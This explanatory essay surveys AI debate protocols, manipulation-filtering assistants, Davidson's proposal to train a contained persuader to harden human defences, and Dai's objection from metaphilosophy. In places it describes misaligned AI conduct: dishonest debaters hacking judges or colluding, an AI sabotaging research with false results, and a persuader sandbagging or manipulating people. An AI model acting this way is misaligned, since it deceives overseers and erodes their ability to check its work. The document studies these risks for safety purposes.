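Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have included a different false prime, but she had to include one somewhere, and each split left fewer numbers it could be. If she had said six, her counts for both halves would have been correct at every stage, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute. The judge only had to check four additions and test whether one number was prime. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred additions and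 one such test would be enough.

The result assumes that the judge is an algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy for debates judged by people. In their one experiment, the judge was a machine that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The researchers thought debate might also work on material the judge does not understand. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, Alice might say the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob might reply that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They would continue until they disagreed about one inference simple enough for the judge to check.

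Debates about moral arguments may be harder to settle, since the judge can't calculate whether the benefits of factory farming are small. Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They worried about a judge who starts with a false belief, because Bob's best argument against it may use premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. They argued that judges need only pass some threshold of ability, beyond which the debaters' ability becomes the limit, but nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

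An honest debater might also want to say that a philosophical question is too hard to answer. The judge should reward this only if the debater can defend it, because debate would be useless if debaters could always win by saying that nobody can know anything. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice one answering confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance, if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

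### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could catch Alice only if he knew which half of her count was false, so he had to be able to count the primes himself. This is a serious problem with real debaters. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that it had come up when people played the debate game with physics questions.

Changing the rules could prevent many other dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. A new rule, cross-examination, let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which had no access to what was said afterward. A liar then had to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy. In theory, cross-examination also extended debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially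 long.

No debate rule the researchers tried could deal with an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and concludes that Bob's objection has failed. Even checking ten random steps, the judge would miss the flaw 90% of the time.

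Honest long arguments can look exactly like flawed ones, so judges can't simply distrust long arguments. In another 100-step argument, every step might be correct while a dishonest opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere but can't say where. Ten steps chosen at random would all pass inspection, but they would also all pass 90% of the time if one of the 100 steps were wrong. A judge who initially thought the two cases equally likely would be only about 53% sure, after ten successful checks, that the argument was the honest one.

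Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is an enormous number that mathematicians know to be the product of smaller primes, because it fails a test that every prime passes, but nobody has found the factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to identify which one, and to keep doing so as the argument splits further.

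Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to find a mistake means very little. The judge had no such warning about the physics arguments. A physicist who has seen many similar problems may be rightly confident of an answer, but an argument that a layperson can follow has to be built quite differently, and the physicist's intuition may not help to find a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

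As a result, if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with that power. In complexity terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, roughly the problems with a short proof that a fast randomised check can verify. If someone is able to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate a person look for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano allowed for exceptions when an argument is small enough to search, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. Later work has pursued both.

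### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side can always win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Each debate starts from a procedure that people could follow in principle, such as written instructions for reviewing medical trials, and some of the steps require human judgment. One AI, Alice, carries out the procedure and writes down every step. A second AI, Bob, can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step.

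People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so where the procedure calls for human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, say 70%. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how this works. Both debaters contribute to a random number that turns the probability into a yes or a no, so neither can choose the result. If Bob objects to Alice's probability, the judge collects 192d² log 100 new human answers to that question, and Alice loses if her probability differs from their average by 1/(4d) or more.

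The number d is about 150 times K, which measures how strongly small errors in the human judgments can change the final result. If K is 1, then d is 150, the permitted error is about 0.17 percentage points, and the judge needs millions of human answers to a single question. That figure is only a rough guide, since the constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary. The number of answers needed grows with the square of K, though not with the length of the procedure. Checking a procedure therefore takes many more human answers when small errors in judgment can change its outcome, as seems to be the case in much of ethics.

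Obfuscation fails here because Alice must write out the whole argument, and Bob has enough compute to check anything she has enough compute to write. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a short computation of its own, while the version people could judge is too long for any AI system to write. The debaters could then explore only one path through the long version, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops a related approach to such problems, using a single prover and no opponent.

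### Putting a probability on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the challenger's job, so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
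4. That claim becomes the next subject of debate, and Alice breaks it down in turn, until the dispute reaches something simple enough for the judge to decide.

Suppose Alice again offers 100 steps with one hidden flaw, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can challenge these estimates, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so on average her challenges gain her nothing. The argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw, because 100 steps at 99% each don't make a strong case. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

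Unfortunately, Bob could do the same to a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can give each one a 99% probability and bring the probability of the whole argument down to 37%. Alice would have to prove that a step deserves 100% rather than 99%, and the debate cannot reliably penalize such a small error.

The protocol therefore requires a stable argument from Alice, meaning that the probability of its conclusion barely changes if the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. In the paper's example, Alice must support a change to a piece of software with enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each test. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 successes out of 100 independent tests would be convincing. If Bob lowered each test's probability of success from 100% to 95%, the conclusion would still be nearly certain. The same reduction would leave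 a probability of only 0.6% if the argument were a chain that needed all 100 steps to hold.

The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol therefore rejects sound arguments that are unstable, but Alice needs to find only one stable argument for her answer, and training should push her to look for one.

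How much this helps depends on how many true conclusions have a stable argument, which the proof does not establish. One researcher who admired the formal work thought the title claimed too much, and that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. That seems fair for the true conclusions that debate would now reject, though protection against false conclusions is worth having by itself. In philosophy, a long deduction in which every premise has to be true would do badly, while a case built from many separate considerations would do better, provided they did not all depend on the same intuition.

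### When the judge is wrong

Debate takes little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In its simplest scheme, one AI, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and a second, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. With about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus one for Alice's result at that step and two for its inputs, 23 in all. A computation a thousand times larger requires 33.

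They proved that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently, so the judge's reading grows far more slowly than the problem. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters. It also treats every bit as equally hard to judge, which makes sense for a logic circuit, where checking a step takes no thought. But a single yes-or-no question in ethics could be as hard to answer as the dispute that led to it.

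A judge who looks at only one step also has only one chance to get the verdict right. Suppose a debate could end on any of a million simple questions, and the judge would answer 99.9% of them correctly. If the final question were picked at random, one verdict in a thousand would be wrong. But the debaters choose where the debate goes, and the judge would get a thousand of the questions wrong. A dishonest debater has to steer the debate to only one of these, and training that rewards winning would reward learning to do so.

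*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Researchers call exploiting these errors judge hacking. On this view, how judges do on the worst questions a debater could lead them to matters more than how they do on average.

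Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggested that juries might help if their members were diverse. Diversity matters because diverse jurors are less likely to make the same mistakes. If seven jurors each err 10% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong about 0.3% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single juror. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from enlarging AI juries from three members to seven. Human jurors who differ in age, politics and profession could still share the moral errors of their century.

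A judge can reach the correct verdict and still be manipulated. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose Alice is right about a new drug and also wants the judge to distrust the regulator. She can pick the true claims that make the regulator look bad and put them first. In the debate about a written-out procedure, she can shift each probability slightly within the permitted error. Holland and colleagues showed that these small biases can carry information about something the judge never asked about, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for biases that persist over several rounds, which limits Alice's manipulation but doesn't eliminate it.

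*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer uses debate to train the system to be honest, and must then show that the system has become good at debate, that debating well means being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

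Training can go wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. Two debaters might learn not to point out each other's flaws. Either would win more by pointing them out, but it can learn this only if it tries doing so during training, so the developer needs some assurance that the agents have explored enough strategies. The sketch includes little discussion of debaters colluding with a judge model, a danger that may be smaller if the judge is much less capable than they are.

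The quality of human judgment matters most in the step from playing well to being honest. Debates end on simple questions that people answer. If debaters can predict which ones people will get wrong, a system can play superbly and still be dishonest. Scattered mistakes do less harm, since the sketch allows for some errors in use. That allowance is reasonable for research, where a later experiment can expose a false result. It is harder to defend for moral and philosophical conclusions, because they rarely get such a test. Dai raised this case in discussing the sketch.

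## Assistants that flag errors and manipulation for the reader

Debate protects people only when someone has arranged one, and most persuasion reaches them through emails, posts and conversations, where no opponent is there to object. An AI assistant could read incoming messages before its user does, then either explain what each one seems designed to achieve or advise the user not to read it.

Christiano made the case for such assistants in a 2021 exchange with Dai, which began in the comments on Christiano's story about a future in which AI systems run most of the economy. Dai asked what would stop nations, political factions and individuals in this future from driving one another mad with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that most people would never encounter it, because their own AI systems would be good enough to keep it away.

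### Spotting a manipulative message and writing one

Suppose an attacker's AI writes many versions of a message and sends Christiano the one most likely to lead him into a mistake. To choose, it has to predict how he will react to each version. An equally capable AI working for Christiano can make the same predictions and see that the message is likely to mislead him. He concluded that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If he is right, a person facing a superhuman persuader doesn't have to match its ability, as long as their assistant can.

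If the message contains a false claim or leads the user toward a false conclusion, the assistant would explain the error. If it contains a threat, the assistant would help the user follow their preferred policy for dealing with threats.

Christiano conceded that the defender starts at a disadvantage, and he thought filtering was the smaller part of the defence. People would ignore most strangers, and anyone who wanted a recipient's attention would put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm that the recipient would recognise on reflection. Detection would then be useful even if it were late or unreliable. If recipients caught only one in twenty manipulative messages, a sender who risked a $1,000 deposit on each would still lose an average of $50 a message.

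He compared the situation to computer security, which some people handle far more carefully than others. Those who were easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future, at least for a while. He didn't think the problem was especially hard in principle, but thought it might still be too hard for civilisation.

### Why the attacker cannot steer an informed assistant

Christiano supported the claim with a simple model. In it, X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, for example on whether a proposed law is just. Nobody can carry out ideal deliberation, so the assistant observes only X′, the conclusion the person actually reaches. It uses X′ to form X″, its best estimate of X, and acts on it. An attacker sends a message, M, to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well.

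If the assistant has all the information the attacker has, including that the attacker sent M, the attacker cannot predict which way X″ will move. If M predictably pushes the person in one direction, the assistant has that information too and treats X′ as weaker evidence about X.

In an invented example, the assistant starts by giving the law a 50% chance of being just. Without reading M, the person reaches the ideal verdict 80% of the time. The attacker wants them to call the law just. After reading M, they call it just 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, so the overall chance of that verdict rises from 50% to 75%.

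| Verdict after reading M | How often the person reaches it | X″ if the assistant doesn't know about M | X″ if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is just | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| The law is unjust | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Average of X″ | | 65% | 50% |

On average, the attacker moves the uninformed assistant by 15 points and the informed one by zero. The informed assistant's average shift would be zero with any other numbers too, because if the attacker could foresee that X″ would rise, an equally well-informed assistant could also foresee it and would already have raised its estimate. Christiano had reasoned similarly about evaluating arguments in meta-execution.

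The model protects the assistant's estimate, but the person still says the law is just 75% of the time, and benefits only if they listen to the assistant or let it act for them. The attack also destroys information. The assistant's best guess about the law would have been right 80% of the time before M arrived, but is right only 65% of the time afterwards, even though the assistant knows all about the attack. That might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to confuse people about the law. An assistant that reads M first can prevent this loss by advising its user not to read it.

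Christiano listed several ways reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation. For an assistant, deferring to its user or accepting correction is quite different from treating the user's judgments as evidence. Other people's behaviour also provides evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the assistant doesn't.

### An ordinary conversation about ethics

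Dai worried about an attack in which he would tell his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name until Christiano adopted some religion, ideology or moral theory and started spreading it to his friends. The AI would also try to keep Christiano's assistant from noticing. Each message could pass for part of a normal conversation about what is right, and Dai asked Christiano what his assistant might say on seeing one. The messages might well contain a philosophical error, but Dai argued that neither Christiano nor his assistant could detect it unless someone had already worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions.

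Christiano replied with a model of the attack. At each turn, the attacker's AI drafts a few things that a person might plausibly say, then sends the one that best promotes the attacker's chosen conclusion. An honest person could have said any of them, but repeatedly selecting remarks this way eventually leads the discussion to a bad conclusion. From a single remark, the assistant can tell that it favours the attacker's conclusion, but not whether it does so by chance. After several, the assistant should detect that they favour that conclusion surprisingly often.

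Suppose an honest speaker's remarks would favour the conclusion half the time, and the attacker picks each remark from four drafts. At least one of the four will favour the conclusion 15 times out of 16. Ten favourable remarks in a row would then occur about 52% of the time with the attacker but only about 0.1% of the time with an honest speaker, so such a run in one conversation would give the assistant very strong evidence of manipulation.

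This is difficult because the assistant has to know how often an honest speaker would favour the conclusion. An honest speaker could favour a true conclusion nearly every time, because honest people often find more to say for it than against it. The assistant sees only the remarks the attacker sent, not the discarded drafts that show the attacker how the conversation would naturally have gone.

Christiano acknowledged this gap. A defender as capable as the attacker could identify which of two remarks favoured the conclusion more, but could not distinguish a rigged conversation from one in which good reasoning led to the same conclusion. He thought this failure was possible only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know that the user and assistant don't, or when the assistant ought to defer to a discussion that includes other people. This exception is large in ethics,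 since few people work out their moral views without hearing from others.

The assistant could try drafting honest remarks itself and comparing them with the ones it receives. But it would need a model of what the speaker would say if nobody were manipulating the conversation, and Dai had already explained why such a model worried him.

### When the filter shapes opinion

Before Christiano gave his model, Dai had guessed that a filter might work by having Christiano's assistant estimate what Dai would say if no AI had manipulated him, and treat anything unusual as a sign that one had. But people change their minds, and Dai might want to discuss an unexpected moral view he had reached. His own assistant might warn him that doing so would make Christiano's assistant more suspicious and more likely to block him, and he might then decide to keep quiet.

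If enough people did the same, collective moral progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what anyone thought. Mistakes in the filters would also be hard to correct, because an assistant couldn't distinguish people who wanted to improve its model from people who wanted to corrupt it.

Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, in which the assistant examines a message's likely effects without trying to judge whether its sender is malicious. But after working through the attack by selection, he agreed that the result was basically what Dai had proposed. He added that the assistant could still judge a remark by the specific reason it misleads. This works well when a remark contains an identifiable error, but helps less when every remark is reasonable and the attacker has only left out the ones that pointed the other way.

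Users could also choose to shut out opposing views. *Project ideas* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that some people may ask their assistants to protect them from accepting views they now find reprehensible, even though some of those views may be correct. Communities might also press their members to use such filters. A slaveholder in 1800 who asked an assistant to block what he saw as abolitionist propaganda would have been very hard to persuade that slavery was wrong.

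More broadly, Christiano suggested that people could put off most moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change had passed. In the meantime, their assistants would not treat whatever strangers sent as evidence about what is good, and any new moral thinking would rely on carefully chosen material. He worried that people might instead keep arguing online and tell their assistants not to protect them from manipulation in those arguments.

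### Training a manipulator to learn its methods

An assistant can match an attacker only if it knows as much about manipulating people. Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed a way to give it that knowledge. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the ideas. An earlier draft, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), explains the procedure in more detail:

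1. Developers train a persuader to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. They reward it for succeeding, by manipulation if necessary, and keep it in a secure environment so that it cannot escape.
2. A second AI, the analyser, studies the conversations for manipulation techniques. It must describe each technique clearly enough for a person to check whether a piece of text uses it.
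3. Developers train a detector, a more limited AI, to recognise those techniques.
4. They train the persuader again, this time on people who have the detector's help. It now needs new techniques to succeed, which the analyser identifies and the detector learns. The cycle continues until the persuader stops finding new ones.

Developers would release the detector to the public but never the persuader. The detector could warn people about manipulation by a chatbot or by either side in a debate, and developers could use it to penalise manipulation when training other systems. They would repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If a newly released system later developed a manipulative technique on its own, the detector would probably have encountered it before, because the developers had trained that generation to manipulate people as effectively as it could.

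The draft suggests that a first detector could learn from existing text. Developers would list 500 true and 500 false claims that are controversial or not obvious, and gather ten justifications for each. An AI would then look for features that appear more often in justifications of the false claims. Some, like an appeal to emotion, are easy to spot. Others are subtler, such as a slight shift in the meaning of "important" between the start of an argument and a later point. A careful reader might miss that shift but could confirm it once the detector flagged it.

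The detector might warn its user that, in similar contexts, a technique was "3X more likely" to come from a deceptive AI than from a truthful one. This is useful, but much weaker evidence than it sounds. If 10% of such messages were deceptive, the warning would raise the probability of deception to 25%, so three out of four flagged messages would still be honest.

Davidson also distinguishes between symmetric techniques, which persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as truths, and asymmetric techniques, such as deductive reasoning, which work much better for truths. The supplement story uses a symmetric technique, because anyone can find a few people who recovered from colds, whatever the treatment. A detector that recognised asymmetric techniques could not only warn users about bad arguments but also show them which arguments deserve more trust.

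The 2022 draft argues that training would encourage this. A truthful persuader gains by using asymmetric techniques, because the detector treats them as a sign of honesty, while a lying persuader can only imitate them. The outcome depends on whether the persuader is better at imitating good arguments than the detector is at recognising them. Christiano's parity claim suggests that the detector could keep up, but this scheme deliberately makes the detector the more limited system.

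### The proposal's admitted weaknesses

Davidson thought the benefits could be fairly large or very small, and didn't expect the method to work on superintelligent AI. He guessed that it might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times more effective computing power than those they could supervise without it. Beyond that, the persuader might use techniques that no person could understand. The analyser would then have nothing useful to describe, although its failure would show that such techniques existed.

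Other techniques may work only in a particular setting. An AI giving advice about a new programming language might mislead people in ways that never came up when it argued about history or science. The draft therefore recommends testing systems on statements like those they will make in use, and with the people who will oversee them. Dai's first question about the proposal was about philosophy, where developers have no list of true and false statements to train on.

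The method also cannot detect some forms of omission. An AI might turn people against a group by never mentioning anything good about it, even though no individual message would contain a manipulation technique. Developers could look for this by comparing the average tone of an AI's answers about different groups. But a person reading a single argument about herbal supplements doesn't have thousands of other answers to compare it with.

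A misaligned persuader might deliberately perform badly if it realised that developers were using it to strengthen people's defences. The detector would then never learn the persuader's best techniques. The experiments also need human participants, so they might take too long for a cautious developer with only a three-month lead over its competitors.

Most seriously, the research could produce powerful manipulation techniques that leak before anyone has a defence. Roger Dearnaley raised this risk in a comment on the proposal. He didn't want people such as criminals, advertising executives and autocrats to have such techniques, and he doubted that anyone could teach the public to resist the techniques without revealing them. He compared the work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and suggested that destroying the results might be safest.

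Dearnaley also suggested that the danger might be smaller, because people probably evolved to resist deception by other people once they had language. Any technique that worked spectacularly well might therefore require superhuman ability to use. If so, a leak would be less useful to human criminals, though it could still help other AI systems. His comparison is a strong argument for tight security but a weaker one against doing the research at all, since a hostile developer could train a persuader without building a detector.

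### What an assistant would show its user

Later proposals focus more on everyday use. Forethought recommended Davidson's method for training AI to point out arguments that persuade equally well whether their conclusions are true or false. It also suggested that an assistant could check facts continuously, search its user's opinions for contradictions, and notice when the user held different arguments to different standards of evidence. That last check would address the bias that Deans-Browne and colleagues measured. For example, an assistant might tell someone that they had accepted an anecdote in favour of gun control and dismissed a similar one against it.

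Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argued for speeding up the development of helpful AI tools, including tools for reasoning. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) described what some of these tools might look like. One companion piece, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), covers personal assistants, including a "guardian angel" that would run on top of its user's email, chat and documents. These designs are meant to encourage builders, and none is a finished product.

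| Design | What the user sees | What the tool checks | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A warning about a manipulation technique | The text, against a list of known techniques | The list, and the labels of true and false behind it |
| Rhetoric highlighting | A flag on particular sentences | Whether they are persuasive but misleading, or misrepresent a cited work | The tool's idea of what is misleading |
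| Community notes for everything | Added context beside the content | Whether a large share of readers find the note helpful | Other readers |
| Reliability tracking | The author's record, with a health warning if it is bad | Past statements on the same topic | Whoever scored those statements |
| Provenance tracing | Where a claim or figure came from and how robust it is | Its sources | The record of sources |
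| Guardian angel | A subtle cue, a question or a full warning | The user's own messages and actions, and signs of haste or fatigue | A system with access to their private life |

Most of these tools check for warning signs around an argument, such as a bad track record or a misquoted source. These are good reasons for suspicion, and a tool can often establish them without deciding whether the argument works. Rhetoric highlighting and the detector come closer to judging the argument itself. They could work well on a claim about colds, because a tool can look up how quickly people recover. But to flag a sentence about an animal's suffering as misleading, a tool would have to rely on a judgment about how much that suffering matters.

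The guardian angel mainly watches for things its user might regret doing, such as sending an angry email, but its graded responses would also suit arguments the user receives. Depending on how serious the problem was, it could do nothing, show a small cue that the user could expand, ask a question, or give a warning with a detailed analysis. It could also alert a trusted third party with the user's consent. Forethought suggests starting with a plugin that flags heated emails. It thinks no part of the full design is obviously out of reach, but expects building it to be a major software project, because people will switch off an assistant that is often wrong or annoying. It also warns that closely related tools could constrain or manipulate their users' choices.

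### Why anyone should believe the warning

Anyone who relies on an assistant needs a reason to think it serves them and not its developer. Forethought suggests that the assistant could give a long justification for each answer, ideally one that people could check at every step. Developers could describe how they trained the system, and outside auditors and whistleblowers could help keep them honest. A government or opposition party with its own AI experts could repeat important experiments, or even a whole training run. Most people would have to rely on the assistant's track record or endorsements from people and institutions they already trusted.

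Forethought also argues for building that trust early. Before anyone knows which side AI will support in a controversy, people may be able to agree that a method is reliable. Once they know which side it supports, anyone who dislikes the answer has a motive to reject the method. This concern is realistic because people tend to rate arguments by their conclusions, and they may well rate assistants the same way.

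Christiano's 2021 story describes how warnings could fail even if nobody corrupts the assistant. People train AI watchdogs to tell them what to be afraid of, and for a time this leads to real improvements. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and eventually people can't tell the real dangers from the bogus ones. They send AI auditors to investigate, but some always report that nothing is wrong, and others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand.

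## The objection that these tools need a theory of philosophical reasoning

A company can test an AI auditor by planting false entries in its accounts and checking whether the auditor finds them. Nobody can test an AI's judgment of moral arguments this way, because people disagree about which arguments contain errors. Dai thinks this problem undermines meta-execution, debate and personal assistants, which all judge arguments. He doubts that anyone can know whether to trust these tools' judgments on philosophical questions without understanding metaphilosophy much better.

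### The argument in steps

Dai has spread his case over many posts and comments. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A tool that judges arguments for people will have to judge philosophical ones.
2. Nobody can be confident in its verdicts on those without knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable.
3. Nobody knows this yet.
4. Therefore, nobody can yet be confident in the tool's verdicts on philosophical arguments.

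Premise 1 is hard to deny. An assistant that assesses a farming law needs some view of how much animals matter, and one that protects its user from manipulation needs a view of what counts as fair persuasion.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from Dai's idea of philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Because philosophy is very slow, he thinks its best use is to find faster methods. People once studied nature by philosophising about it, then used philosophy to work out how to do science, which answered their questions much faster. Metaphilosophy would do the same for philosophy itself. Dai would consider metaphilosophy solved when people understood philosophical reasoning at least as well as they now understand mathematics or science.

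The objection depends mostly on premise 2. A mathematician can settle a dispute with a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of others finding and repairing mistakes, but philosophers keep producing counterarguments. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question, which would be a problem for debate because it stops at a fixed limit. He has since added that the tree of arguments and replies grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it a given question requires. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, replies. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about what they show.

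He also compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can change its answer, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the computer prints "yes" on day 1, "no" on day 40 and "yes" on day 900, then never changes its answer again. Someone watching on day 9,000 still can't be sure that the answer is final. If philosophy works like this, a conclusion that has survived every objection so far may still be wrong. Christiano's best answer to the problem of unreasonably compelling arguments in meta-execution was that an argument that survives every inspection is probably sound.

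The conclusion is only that nobody can be confident in the tool, and the tool might still be right. Dai (2019) discussed this in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* with a reader called William_S, who suggested that people might solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future even if the best possible future were out of reach. Dai saw "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" in this way, but didn't want to rely on it. William_S accepted the weaker claim that neglecting philosophy risks losing a great deal of value, which the argument supports better than the claim that all other efforts are doomed without it, which William_S didn't accept.

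### What a copy of the judge would leave out

Developers might hope to do without a theory by training a model on how philosophers reason. Dai divides that reasoning into three activities: people propose new arguments, evaluate existing ones, and gradually change how they do both because of what they have considered. He thinks machine learning might work for evaluation, and developers could then search for the arguments the model rates highest. But there is little training data on how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe how thinking about an argument changes the thinker.

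For example, a reader might notice that she feels no more sympathy for a thousand suffering animals than for ten, and from then on give less weight to that kind of feeling, even in arguments about foreign aid. A model trained on her earlier ratings would still score arguments by her old standards. Debate supplies new arguments, since each debater looks for ones that its opponent has missed. But a reward model used in place of the judge applies the same standards until someone retrains it.

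Dai accepts that a copied evaluator might still work well. He objects that without understanding the original, nobody could tell whether the copy would eventually reach different answers.

One commenter on his post suggested that, as a check, researchers could build a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of the models found acceptable. Dai replied that every model might fail on some class of problems that nobody had yet thought to test. He considered this approach much riskier than solving metaphilosophy, or than giving a group of excellent philosophers and AI researchers a safe place to think without time pressure.

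### Instructions for people, or algorithms for machines

In a discussion of Christiano's approach, Dai could think of only two forms that knowledge of metaphilosophy might take, and he found neither very plausible.

One is a set of instructions that people, or models of people, could follow to handle philosophical arguments safely and correctly, and reasons to believe the instructions work. He compared this to a detailed design for meta-execution with evidence behind it. In the argument about factory farming, the instructions might specify how far a copy should trust its intuition about suffering, even when the intuition stays the same after the case is reworded.

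Dai doubted that such instructions could make anyone safe, because natural language is imprecise and humans are "full of unknown security holes". For example, people told to "distrust intuitions that serve your own interests" have to decide which intuitions those are, and self-interest can distort that decision too.

The other form is a set of algorithms that reason about philosophy in a formal language, plus a reliable way to translate ordinary arguments into it. A computer could then run the algorithms, and an argument's eloquence would not affect the result. Dai thought this was very far beyond what people now know and a poor fit with current AI design, including deep learning and Christiano's own schemes. Much of the difficulty would also lie in the translation, since someone would have to define "great suffering" and "small benefit" precisely, and people who reject the conclusion about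 factory farming could reject the definitions.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to work toward a theory of philosophical reasoning. It treats wisdom as a set of rules of thumb for predicting what would happen in the world if an agent planned and reasoned in a particular way. Researchers can build on a definition like this, but it doesn't show whether a particular moral argument is sound.

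Dai was therefore not very optimistic about metaphilosophy either. He thought success might depend on an insight whose form he couldn't foresee, or on having a long time to develop the formal version without an arms race. In an early post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he gave one reason for hope. So few people had thought seriously about the subject that some easy discoveries might remain.

Christiano's small core for reasoning is fairly close to Dai's idea of instructions. In its crudest form, the core would be a giant table of people's answers to simple questions. Christiano expected it to automate the process by which people answer questions such as which decision theory (a rule for choosing among actions) is correct, not to contain the answers themselves. He therefore thought it would look more like a solution to metaphilosophy.

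If people understood the core explicitly, they might have the knowledge that premise 2 requires. The messier kind, learned from humans, might reason just as well, but people would have to trust it without knowing why it worked.

### Trusting a reasoner without a theory

People trust many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it brought fevers down. People can't check philosophical reasoning by observing results like this, so a counterexample to premise 2 has to show that they can recognise good philosophical reasoning without a theory or a test.

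The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people already judge philosophical views without a theory of philosophical reasoning. One example is the rejection of average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. If a billion people live in torment, with a wellbeing of −100 each, adding another billion at −90 raises the average to −95, so the view counts the extra billion miserable lives as an improvement. Many philosophers treat cases like this as strong evidence against the view.

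Bentham's Bulldog adds that evolution gave people this ability while selecting only for survival and reproduction, whereas developers could aim for it directly. The blogger thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even AIs that fell short would probably come closer than humans. But the blogger concedes that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, leaving it wrong if it started from the wrong intuitions.

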